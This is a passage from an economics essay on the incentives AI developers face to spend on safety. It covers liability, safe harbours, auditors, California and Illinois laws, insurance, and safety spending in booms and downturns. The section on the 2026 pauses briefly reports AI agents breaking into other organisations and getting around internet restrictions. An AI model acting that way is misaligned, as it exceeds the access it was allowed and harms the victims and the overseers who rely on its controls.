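A firm with assets of 20 can lose only 20 even if it causes harm of 100, so strict liability gives it only a fifth of the proper incentive to take care. Negligence gives a stronger incentive because a firm that takes care owes nothing, even for harm that care doesn't prevent. In this example, strict liability gets firms to take care only if their assets are at least 40, and negligence only if their assets are at least 16.

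Courts have much more to do under a negligence rule, because they must work out afterwards how careful the firm was. If they never blame a careful firm, they must still catch at least 80 percent of careless ones to make care worthwhile for the firm that can pay only 20. If they wrongly blame careful firms 10 percent of the time, they must catch at least 86 percent. At that same rate of wrongful blame, catching 22 percent is enough for a firm that can pay the full 100.

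Those rates are hard to achieve for AI. Courts have few settled standards for what reasonable care means when a company trains a large model, and the victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. If only half the victims of the firm with 20 could identify it and sue, the firm would expect to pay 0.5 if it were careless, so spending 0.8 on care would no longer be worthwhile.

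A negligence rule also lets a careful firm ignore the risk that remains. The firm in the table still causes expected harm of 3 and pays nothing for it, so it may keep selling a product whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Full strict liability would make such a product unprofitable.

Firms respond to limits on what victims can collect. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5 to 9 percent. A large AI company could likewise put its riskiest product in a thinly funded subsidiary, and an AI start-up may be judgment-proof simply because it has few assets. Even the richest developers could not pay for all the damage from a big enough catastrophe, especially if their assets lost value at the same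 time.

### What a safe harbour is worth

A safe harbour is legal protection for a firm that meets a stated standard of care. It could be a valuable reward that costs the government almost nothing, but its value depends on how much the developer fears being sued without it.

A careful developer that can pay 100 expects to pay 3 under strict liability, so complete protection is worth 3 to it. Under negligence with accurate courts, it already expects to pay nothing, so protection is worth nothing to it. If courts wrongly blamed careful developers in one case out of five, protection would be worth 0.6 plus any legal fees it saved. A developer with assets of 20 would value the same protection at only 0.12. Safe harbours therefore appeal most to rich developers, and a legislature that wants to attract them needs to credibly threaten those who stay outside with liability.

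*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the best-known proposal of this kind. The government would authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when customers misused their models. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply to them.

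Ball proposes certifying companies rather than individual models because developers update their models almost weekly. Certificates would then go out of date less often, although a company's practices can also change quickly. He also wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

The protection covers only customer misuse. If a criminal used a certified company's model to plan an attack, the victims couldn't recover their losses from the developer. But if an AI agent broke into somebody's computer while carrying out a harmless request, the developer would presumably still be liable, because nobody would have misused the agent. I would expect many lawsuits about cases in between, such as a vague request that the agent interpreted in a harmful way.

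This reward comes at the expense of misuse victims, who lose a claim against what may be the only party with money. The protection can also stop a developer from doing more than the standard requires. Suppose another 0.5 of care would cut the risk from 3 percent to 2 percent. Society would gain 1, but a fully protected developer would gain nothing. The private bodies would have to keep raising the standard, and developers might then hide cheap precautions from them, as the ratchet effect predicts.

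### Private regulators and lenient certifiers

A related proposal relies less on a promised reward. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that companies should have to hire a private regulator licensed by the government, the kind of scheme that Bova and colleagues modelled. For example, if the government set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, a bank's regulator might build software that automatically samples transactions and tests the bank's AI systems.

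Hadfield and Clark, one of whom works at Anthropic, want to solve two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules, but if they leave the rules to industry, unelected people make choices about values that the public should make. Participation in their scheme is compulsory, so it doesn't depend on the government keeping a promise of legal protection. But the government must keep judging the private regulators by results, which is hard when the disasters in question are rare.

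Either system can fail if developers choose whoever is easiest to satisfy. In the example, an honest certifier makes the developer spend 0.8 on care. A lenient one issues the same certificate without requiring that care, so the developer would pay it up to 0.8 more. Licensing can offset this if certifiers stand to lose enough future business. A certifier with future business worth 10 would stay honest if leniency brought at least an 8 percent chance of losing its licence.

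AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to the main American proposals, under which developers would typically select and pay their certifiers. Good evidence for the objection comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment there by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

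Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring pollution is much easier than measuring the safety of an AI model, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to detect.

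Anthropic has suggested something close to the central fund. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a policy framework from June in which the company proposes funding evaluators with government or pooled money, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

### What California enacted

In 2025, California senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 proposed a safe harbour that would give legal protection to developers with certified models. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Legislators weakened the protection as the bill advanced, and the version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 did not include it.

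| Version of SB 813 | What a developer got for passing a check |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity from civil claims over harm caused by the certified model |
| May 2025 | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut |
| June 2026 | Recognition under a voluntary "advanced safety standard" |
| Signed September 2026 | The right to have a court treat the audit as relevant evidence |

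The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March version, and the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version. The change between them was larger than it may look, because the victim in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that the victim can rebut may add little.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

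A careful developer could still gain from a good audit. If the audit cut the chance of a court wrongly blaming the developer from 20 percent to 10, the developer's expected payment in the earlier example would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. But a victim can also use a bad audit against a developer, and the companion law makes audit reports more useful to victims.

That bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day. It regulates auditors but doesn't protect the companies they audit from lawsuits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without joining a public register. The auditor's report must describe each deficiency and any important evidence the auditor couldn't get. A developer that orders a voluntary audit therefore risks paying for a document that helps somebody sue it, so some developers may choose not to order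 one.

The two laws deal with part of the problem of lenient auditors:

- An auditor that wants the state's designation can charge the company market rates but can't make its fee depend on the result.
- Registered auditors can't examine their own work or have a financial interest in the company that would be likely to impair their independence.
- They can't assign someone to audit work for which that person had material responsibility as the company's employee in the past 12 months.
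- The state can remove dishonest auditors from the register, and auditors can't punish employees who report misconduct.

Developers can still choose the most lenient auditor on the list. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could treat a company leniently and apply for a job there the following week.

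The immunity in the original SB 813 never became law, so no promise was broken. But a developer that started preparing for certification in spring 2025 would have badly overestimated the reward. Connecticut's pilot scheme, enacted in spring 2026, is closer to the original idea. It allows the state to approve up to five verification organisations, and AI Frontiers reports that their certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely.

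### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 imposes safety requirements on developers instead of offering them rewards. It applies to companies that develop large general-purpose models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and from 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

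OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which imposes the same duties on their large rivals. A careful developer depends on Illinois keeping the rule until 2028, but not on a court or customer rewarding it later. The state could postpone the rule, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems, or Congress could override it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require audits by federally licensed organisations.

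The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, rather than whether its AI is safe, so a company with modest plans could get a clean report. The public summaries should still help victims and customers, who currently often can't tell whether a developer kept to its plan.

### How insurance could reward care every year

Liability rewards care only by making a rare disaster less expensive, which is a weak motive for a manager who expects to leave before one happens. An insurer can turn the same benefit into a discount on this year's premium. If it covers the full harm of 100 and adds nothing for overheads, it charges a careless firm 5 and a careful one 3, so a firm that spends 0.8 on care saves 2 on its premium.

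The insurer has to be able to tell careful firms from careless ones. If it charges every firm 5, an insured firm gains nothing from care and stops taking it, even if it would have been careful without insurance. The insurer doesn't have to be right every time, though. With a discount of 2, care is worthwhile as long as a careful firm is at least 40 percentage points more likely to get the discount than a careless one.

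Insurers have a stronger motive than certifiers to examine developers closely, since insurers pay if their assessment is wrong. AI Frontiers recommends compulsory insurance for this reason. Compulsion matters because judgment-proof firms have little interest in full cover. The careless firm with assets of 20 expects to lose 1 under strict liability, so it won't voluntarily pay 5 for insurance that mostly protects other people. If the law required full cover, the firm would pay 5 without care or 3.8 with it, including the cost of care, so it would choose to be careful. The financial guarantees proposed in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* would work similarly.

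Texas offers some evidence that requiring insurance can work. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a rule requiring oil and gas producers to put up insurance, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and they produced less, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms with better records. A similar rule for AI could also leave fewer, larger developers, removing some reckless start-ups along with some careful ones that couldn't afford the premium.

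But oil insurers had long records of spills and leaks, while AI insurers have very few claims to learn from, and experience with last year's model may be of little use in assessing this year's. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that even in established markets insurers often do less to reduce their customers' risks than the theory predicts. An insurer that pays for better inspections also helps its competitors, who can copy its requirements.

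Insurance contracts usually last a year, which limits how much safety work a premium discount can encourage. Suppose a developer spends 4 on a monitoring system that would earn a discount of 2 every year, so that it would break even after two years. If the insurer stops covering AI after one year, a developer that can pay damages still benefits from being less likely to cause harm, but one that is judgment-proof (too poor to pay them) may never recover the remaining 2.

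### Cover that may not exist

Insurers have started to exclude some AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that insurers are drafting broad exclusions while selling separate cover for AI. It compares this with cyber risks, which insurers first covered by accident under general policies, then excluded, and finally covered under separate policies.

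Separate AI insurance policies would be better for rewarding safety than general ones, because an insurer that sells them has to ask about AI. A broad AI exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike. Victims can still sue, so customers who lose their cover might insist that a developer promise to compensate them, which would give them a self-interested reason to prefer a developer with enough money to keep the promise.

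The largest developers have struggled to get enough insurance. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although lawsuits could cost billions. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. A developer that insures itself has a strong incentive to avoid losses it can afford, but it gets no annual premium discount for safety, and no outsider with money at stake inspects its work.

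Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted by CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk is plausible, even though companies have legal reasons to list even remote risks in a prospectus. Insurers can cover house fires because houses seldom all burn at once, but thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, and a single flaw could produce claims from all of them on the same day.

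If insurers will not cover the full harm from a catastrophe, requiring developers to insure against all of it would amount to a ban. A legislature could instead require as much cover as insurers will sell, but a developer would then have no more reason to prevent a disaster that far exceeded its cover and assets than one that just exhausted them. Insurance is therefore most promising for moderate, fairly frequent harms and least useful for catastrophes, where the public most needs developers to be careful.

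### How firmly a legislature can bind itself

Courts impose liability regardless of what buyers prefer, but legislatures can remove it, even after the harm has occurred. Congress has done so at least once, while the victims' lawsuits were in progress.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US telephone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without court warrants. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits after newspapers revealed the programme. In 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss such a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on written assurances that the programme was lawful and the president had authorised it. A judge dismissed the main group of cases the next year, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. Barack Obama's presidential campaign had said in 2007 that he would support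 a filibuster of any bill with this immunity, but he voted for the final bill nine months later.

One company, Qwest, had reportedly refused to hand over its customers' call records because it doubted the request was legal. The immunity removed the legal advantage Qwest had gained by being careful. Congress's argument was that companies that expect to be held liable for trusting the government may refuse to help in the next emergency. A government that depends on a few AI developers could find the same argument persuasive after a disaster, particularly if a large judgment would bankrupt one of them.

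Legislatures can also take back a safe harbour. US courts presume that a new law doesn't apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says it does. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to sick miners who had left the industry before Congress passed it. In 1998 the court struck down a similar burden on a company that had left coal mining decades earlier. Congress's power to impose such burdens therefore has limits, but a developer could hardly rely on them.

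The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a useful model for a safe harbour that keeps protecting work already done. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear plant, so Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two. The plants now share a much larger fund, and every operator must pay into it after a serious accident at any of them. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Congress has renewed the act several times, but plants already licensed would have kept their protection if it had expired. However, a cap on liability makes even a rich operator partly judgment-proof.

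A law could similarly protect an AI developer against claims over models it released while certified, even if a later legislature closed the scheme. The law would need an exception for developers that lied to the certifier or kept selling a model after learning of a danger.

A promise to introduce liability later is much weaker than liability already in force. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help victims who couldn't see inside the system that had harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty of care, such as certain duties in the AI Act, courts could also have presumed, under some conditions, that the breach caused the harm. Companies that kept to those duties would have been safer from this presumption, so the directive would have rewarded compliance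 with the AI Act as well as punishing carelessness.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Developers that had built up records to defend themselves under that directive lost only part of the benefit, because the EU had already adopted a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and makes companies strictly liable when a defect injures somebody, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Only individuals can claim, so a company that loses money to an AI-assisted cyberattack will have to rely on national law.

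## Why safety spending can fall in a downturn, and also in a boom

Cutting safety work saves a developer money now, while any resulting lawsuits or lost customers hurt it later. In a downturn, a developer close to bankruptcy may cut safety work because it cares less about those later losses. Safety spending can also fall in a boom, when a developer in a race can gain more by cutting corners today.

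The condition for repeat purchases shows roughly how large these effects can be. A developer stays careful if its margin m is at least s(1 − d) / (dq). Here s is what it saves by cutting safety for one period, d is the weight it puts on next period's profit, and q is the chance that buyers find out. In the table, q is always 10 percent.

| Situation | s | d | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
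| Downturn with a high risk of failure | 10 | 0.7 | 42.9 |
| Race | 30 | 0.9 | 33.3 |
| Race between firms at high risk of failure | 30 | 0.7 | 128.6 |

A developer with a margin of 15 would be careful in normal times but not in the other three situations. Much smaller changes would also make it start cutting safety, such as s rising above 13.5 or d falling below about 0.87. If money next period is worth 95 percent of money today, d falls that far when the chance of going out of business in a period rises from about 5 percent to 8.5 percent.

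### Firms that may not survive

In Vojislav Maksimovic and Sheridan Titman's 1991 article *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, as in Klein and Leffler's model, a firm keeps quality high to protect its future sales, but debt can weaken this incentive. Suppose a firm owes 100 at the end of the month and will have only 95 if it spends 10 on safety work. Doing the work would bankrupt the firm, and its owners would get nothing from its good name, whereas skipping it would leave 105, enough to pay the debt and survive. The owners are better off skipping the work even if every customer will find out. Customers who understand this will trust an indebted supplier less, even before it has done anything wrong.

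The threat of a lawsuit also becomes weaker, because a firm that has lost most of its assets may be judgment-proof.

Scarce credit can discourage safety work at healthier firms. In the worked example, a developer spends 10 for a promised reward of 15, so it needs a 67 percent chance of being paid to break even. If the reward comes a year later and the developer has to borrow the 10, it needs a 72 percent chance at 8 percent interest and a 79 percent chance at 18 percent interest. Some AI companies already face rates like that. The yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reached almost 18 percent in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). A developer that can't borrow at all may have to turn down safety work that would certainly pay for itself.

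Fixed costs make the problem worse because a developer can cancel a safety project more easily than a data-centre contract. A developer with revenue of 100, a fixed computing bill of 70, and other costs of 20, including safety work, makes a profit of 10. If revenue falls by 15 percent, it has to cut its other costs by a quarter to break even. If revenue falls by 30 percent, the computing bill uses up all the remaining revenue.

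Customers also have less to spend in a downturn. In the market with 30 keen buyers, each would pay 25 extra for a safer model, and the developer needs 23.3 from each to cover its costs. If that extra fell by 7 percent, the safer model would disappear, even though each buyer would still value it at more than twice its unit cost. Voters may be no more dependable, if concern about AI fades in recessions as concern about climate change seems to. Even while the market was growing, some organisations cut back on Anthropic's products because of usage costs, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

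A downturn could also make it less tempting to cut safety. If rivals run out of money too, the race slows and a developer gains less by skipping tests. A commenter on the forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* points out that AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, and that a glut of data centres would make computing cheap. A developer that had already agreed to buy computing at a fixed price would benefit less from the lower prices. In the example, s would have to fall from 10 to about 2.6 to offset the drop in d to 0.7.

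### The temptation in a boom

In their 1986 article *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner consider firms that have agreed to keep prices high. Any firm could undercut the others and win their customers, but the agreement would then collapse. A firm gains the most from undercutting when demand is unusually high, but it loses the profits from the agreement later, when demand is back to normal. The agreement is therefore hardest to keep in a boom.

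A developer deciding whether to test a new model properly is in a similar position. Releasing it a month early is worth much more when thousands of companies are choosing their first AI supplier than when most have already chosen.

High profits encourage a developer to be careful only if it expects them to last. The developer earns this period's normal margin whether or not it cuts safety spending, so only the margin it expects in later periods can give it a reason not to.

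Rotemberg and Saloner assume that high demand today does not make high demand tomorrow more likely, an assumption that has fit AI poorly so far. If the developer in the race expects its margin to grow by 5 percent each period, the margin it needs today falls from 33.3 to 17.5. If it expects its margin to shrink by 5 percent each period, it needs 50.9. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington made a similar point about cartels in 1991, that at a given level of demand, cheating is more tempting when demand is falling than when it is rising. By this reasoning, a developer would be most tempted to cheat late in a boom, when it still has plenty of customers to win but doubts that they will stay.

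### Evidence from airlines, factories and mines

Nancy Rose's 1990 article *Profitability and Product Quality* covers 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the pattern doesn't prove that a shortage of money was to blame.

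Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios looked at lost luggage and late flights in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013). Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, as Maksimovic and Titman's model predicts, but it was better in bankruptcy than in distress. One likely reason is that US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it suspends most payments to its creditors, so it no longer has to find cash by neglecting its customers. An airline that risks annoying passengers with lost luggage, which they notice straight away, might be even more willing to neglect work they can't see, although safety regulators limit how far it can go.

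*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, provides stronger evidence that money itself affects safety. It combines companies' accounts with US government records of injuries at individual workplaces. Companies with more debt had higher injury rates. Injury rates also rose after companies' cash flow fell unexpectedly, and dropped after it increased. One of the increases came from a temporary tax break in 2004 for companies bringing home foreign profits. Whether a company benefited had little to do with its safety record, which makes it more likely that the cash caused the improvement. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so cutting safety probably cost their owners money in the end.

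Kerwin Charles, Matthew Johnson, Melvin Stephens and Do Lee found both effects in metal mining in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2019), which used changes in world metal prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased, because safety work took time away from digging up valuable ore. But when a mine's owner received extra cash without any change in the value of the ore, injuries fell. In the condition, a price rise increases s, while extra cash makes the future more secure. The first effect was stronger in mining.

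AI developers in a boom resemble the first group of mines. They have more money for safety, but each week of delay also costs them more. The comparison is limited because a mine can sell its metal at the world price whatever its safety record, while an AI developer with a poor one could lose customers.

### Why accident figures can improve in a recession

Official figures often suggest that workplaces become safer in recessions. In *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?* (2006), Jan Boone and Jan van Ours found that in a group of mostly rich countries, reported accidents fell when unemployment rose, but fatal accidents did not. A worker who fears losing their job can keep quiet about a minor injury, but an employer can't easily hide a death. Boone and van Ours concluded that workers were probably reporting fewer accidents rather than having fewer. They and two colleagues later found,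 using Austrian records, that workers who reported an accident were more likely to be fired afterwards.

The same could happen at an AI company. Engineers who expect layoffs may not want to be the ones who report that a model has escaped its restrictions. Outsiders would then see fewer reported incidents just as the risk was growing. Their silence would also lower q, the chance of discovery. If q fell from 10 to 5 percent in the downturn example, the margin needed would double from 42.9 to 85.7.

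### Companies that kept spending in 2008

Evidence from the financial crisis of 2007–2009 is more encouraging. Caroline Flammer and Ioannis Ioannou compared companies whose long-term debt came due shortly before credit became expensive with companies whose debt came due shortly after (*Strategic Management during the Financial Crisis*, 2021). They treat the timing as close to random, since the companies had mostly borrowed years earlier. Companies that had to refinance at higher rates cut jobs and spending on buildings and equipment, but kept up research and corporate social responsibility, which covers how a company treats its workers, customers and surroundings. Companies that made this choice did better after the crisis.

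It is unclear whether managers would protect AI safety spending as research or cut it because it consists largely of salaries and computing. Social responsibility ratings also reward policies that outsiders can see, so a company in trouble may have more reason to keep those policies than to keep hidden tests.

Karl Lins, Henri Servaes and Ane Tamayo report in *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* (2017) that the shares of companies with high ratings for social responsibility returned 4 to 7 percentage points more in 2008–2009 than those of companies with low ratings. The highly rated companies' sales and profits also held up better, and they could borrow more. If AI developers could count on a similar reward for being trusted, a good reputation would be worth most when d is low, which would offset some of the pressure to cut safety.

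The effect may depend on the kind of crisis. People had lost trust in companies generally in 2008, so those that seemed honest stood out. *Does CSR Matter in Times of Crisis?* (2021), by Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues, found no evidence that social responsibility raised returns during the stock market crash at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI downturn that followed a scandal would be more like 2008. One caused by investors paying for too many data centres might not give careful developers any advantage.

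### Ethics and trust teams in 2022 and 2023

Technology companies cut several teams that worked on responsible AI when interest rates rose and the pandemic boom ended. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, soon after reporting its first fall in quarterly revenue. In November Elon Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff, including nearly everyone on the team that studied whether its algorithms were fair. Twitter had just taken on about $13 billion of debt to finance his purchase, so it closely resembled the indebted firms in Maksimovic and Titman's model.

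Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. The company reduced it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in early 2023, while laying off 10,000 employees, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft kept a separate office that wrote its rules for responsible AI. Platformer also reported that a Microsoft executive had told the team there was great pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, so saving money may not have been the only motive.

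Meta made its next cut in November 2023, when its quarterly revenue was growing by more than 20 percent. The Information reported that the company broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

These companies earned most of their money from advertising, software and cloud services, and none of the teams worked mainly on preventing catastrophes. The cuts still show that managers regarded those teams' work as easier to drop than product development, in bad years and in a good one.

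### Cuts and broken pledges during rapid growth

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune that summer that the number of staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Many of those who left had resigned. OpenAI's sales grew quickly throughout this period.

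The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic dropped its best-known safety pledge during one of the fastest expansions of any company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous, had committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under a new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its revenue then grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

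A shortage of money can't explain that decision, but the race can, since a pause harms a developer most when its rivals are close behind. Anthropic also made a public safety argument. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors carried on. He may be right if less careful developers would take the lead during a pause. Either way, a pledge that lapses when rivals are close gives the public little protection in a tight race.

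Outsiders can't measure how AI developers' safety spending changes from year to year, because the companies don't publish consistent figures. In March 2026, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working full-time on AI safety, in companies and elsewhere, rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Safety work has therefore probably grown in absolute terms during the boom, but it could still have shrunk as a share of developers' spending, since their computing budgets grew much faster.

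### The pauses of 2026

Developers also interrupted their own work during the boom. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after discovering that its models had hacked three organisations.

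*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI's revenue still rose by about 49 percent that quarter, to roughly $10 billion. A developer can slow down even while its revenue is growing.

The incidents may have changed OpenAI's calculation, because public attention meant it could no longer expect a careless decision to go unnoticed. If an incident raises the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent, the margin needed in the race falls from 33.3 to 6.7. This effect will fade if public attention fades. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, because agents that escape its controls endanger OpenAI itself.

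Anthropic's next delay, of at least six weeks, did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. On 30 November he announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making models behave as people intend), security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

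Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart. Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus in October that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the delay counts against that reading. But Amodei still rejects a full stop, and in the essay announcing the delay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He wants the law to block the training of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities, which would make his rivals wait too.

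Part of the extra work is private safety, which protects Anthropic itself. The company is building restricted computing clusters to stop hackers from stealing its models, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A stolen model could endanger the public, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable asset. The company could also afford the delay because it had just raised more money than any company in history, so its decision is little evidence of what it would do if money were short.

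### Fixed bills and usage-based revenue

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion in October, and *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* gives a later figure of about $895 billion. The company's third-quarter revenue was around $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year at that rate. If the $895 billion were spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year, so Anthropic would have to keep growing just to pay for computing it has already ordered.

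Its income is much less certain, because many customers can cut their use at short notice. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus warns that slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements. The earlier example had the same combination, and a modest fall in revenue there forced deep cuts in everything except computing.

For now the company has large reserves. It had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, and raised another $107 billion by selling shares in November. Together these would cover about a quarter of its computing commitments. It reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, including a $5 billion charge for buying hardware at inflated prices. Its reported losses can be misleading, though. Mowshowitz explains that a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year came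 from an accounting adjustment when the company's value rose, and that the company took in more cash than it spent in that period.

### Pressure from shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, during a sell-off in technology stocks. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 17.9 percent between 6 October and 20 November (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The prices below come from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) and the reports already mentioned.

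| Date in 2026 | Share price | What the price is |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Price set for the initial sale |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day's close, after opening at $111.50 |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the initial price |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Low during the day |
| 2 December | $111.78 | Close |
| 4 December | $126.00 | Record close |

Amodei announced the training delay between the November low and the December record, so investors don't seem to have punished the company for it. They may not have rewarded it either. Late on 3 December the company learned that it would join the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds have to track, and news of weak sales at OpenAI came out the same evening. Most of the recovery came before this news, but the whole market was moving sharply, so the effect of the delay can't be isolated.

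Investors seem to regard safety regulation mainly as a cost. CNA attributed part of the November sell-off to Democratic victories in the midterm elections, which raised the odds of stricter rules and a slower, more expensive expansion of AI.

A fall in Anthropic's share price makes it harder for the company to raise money and leaves employees paid partly in shares poorer, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. The price also depends on years of future growth. The investment research firm Morningstar valued the shares at $92 on the assumption that annual revenue would grow nearly sevenfold in five years, with estimates from $25 to $188 in other scenarios, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026). If a delay makes investors doubt that growth, the shares could lose far more value than the company loses in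 sales that quarter.

### Who can stop a release

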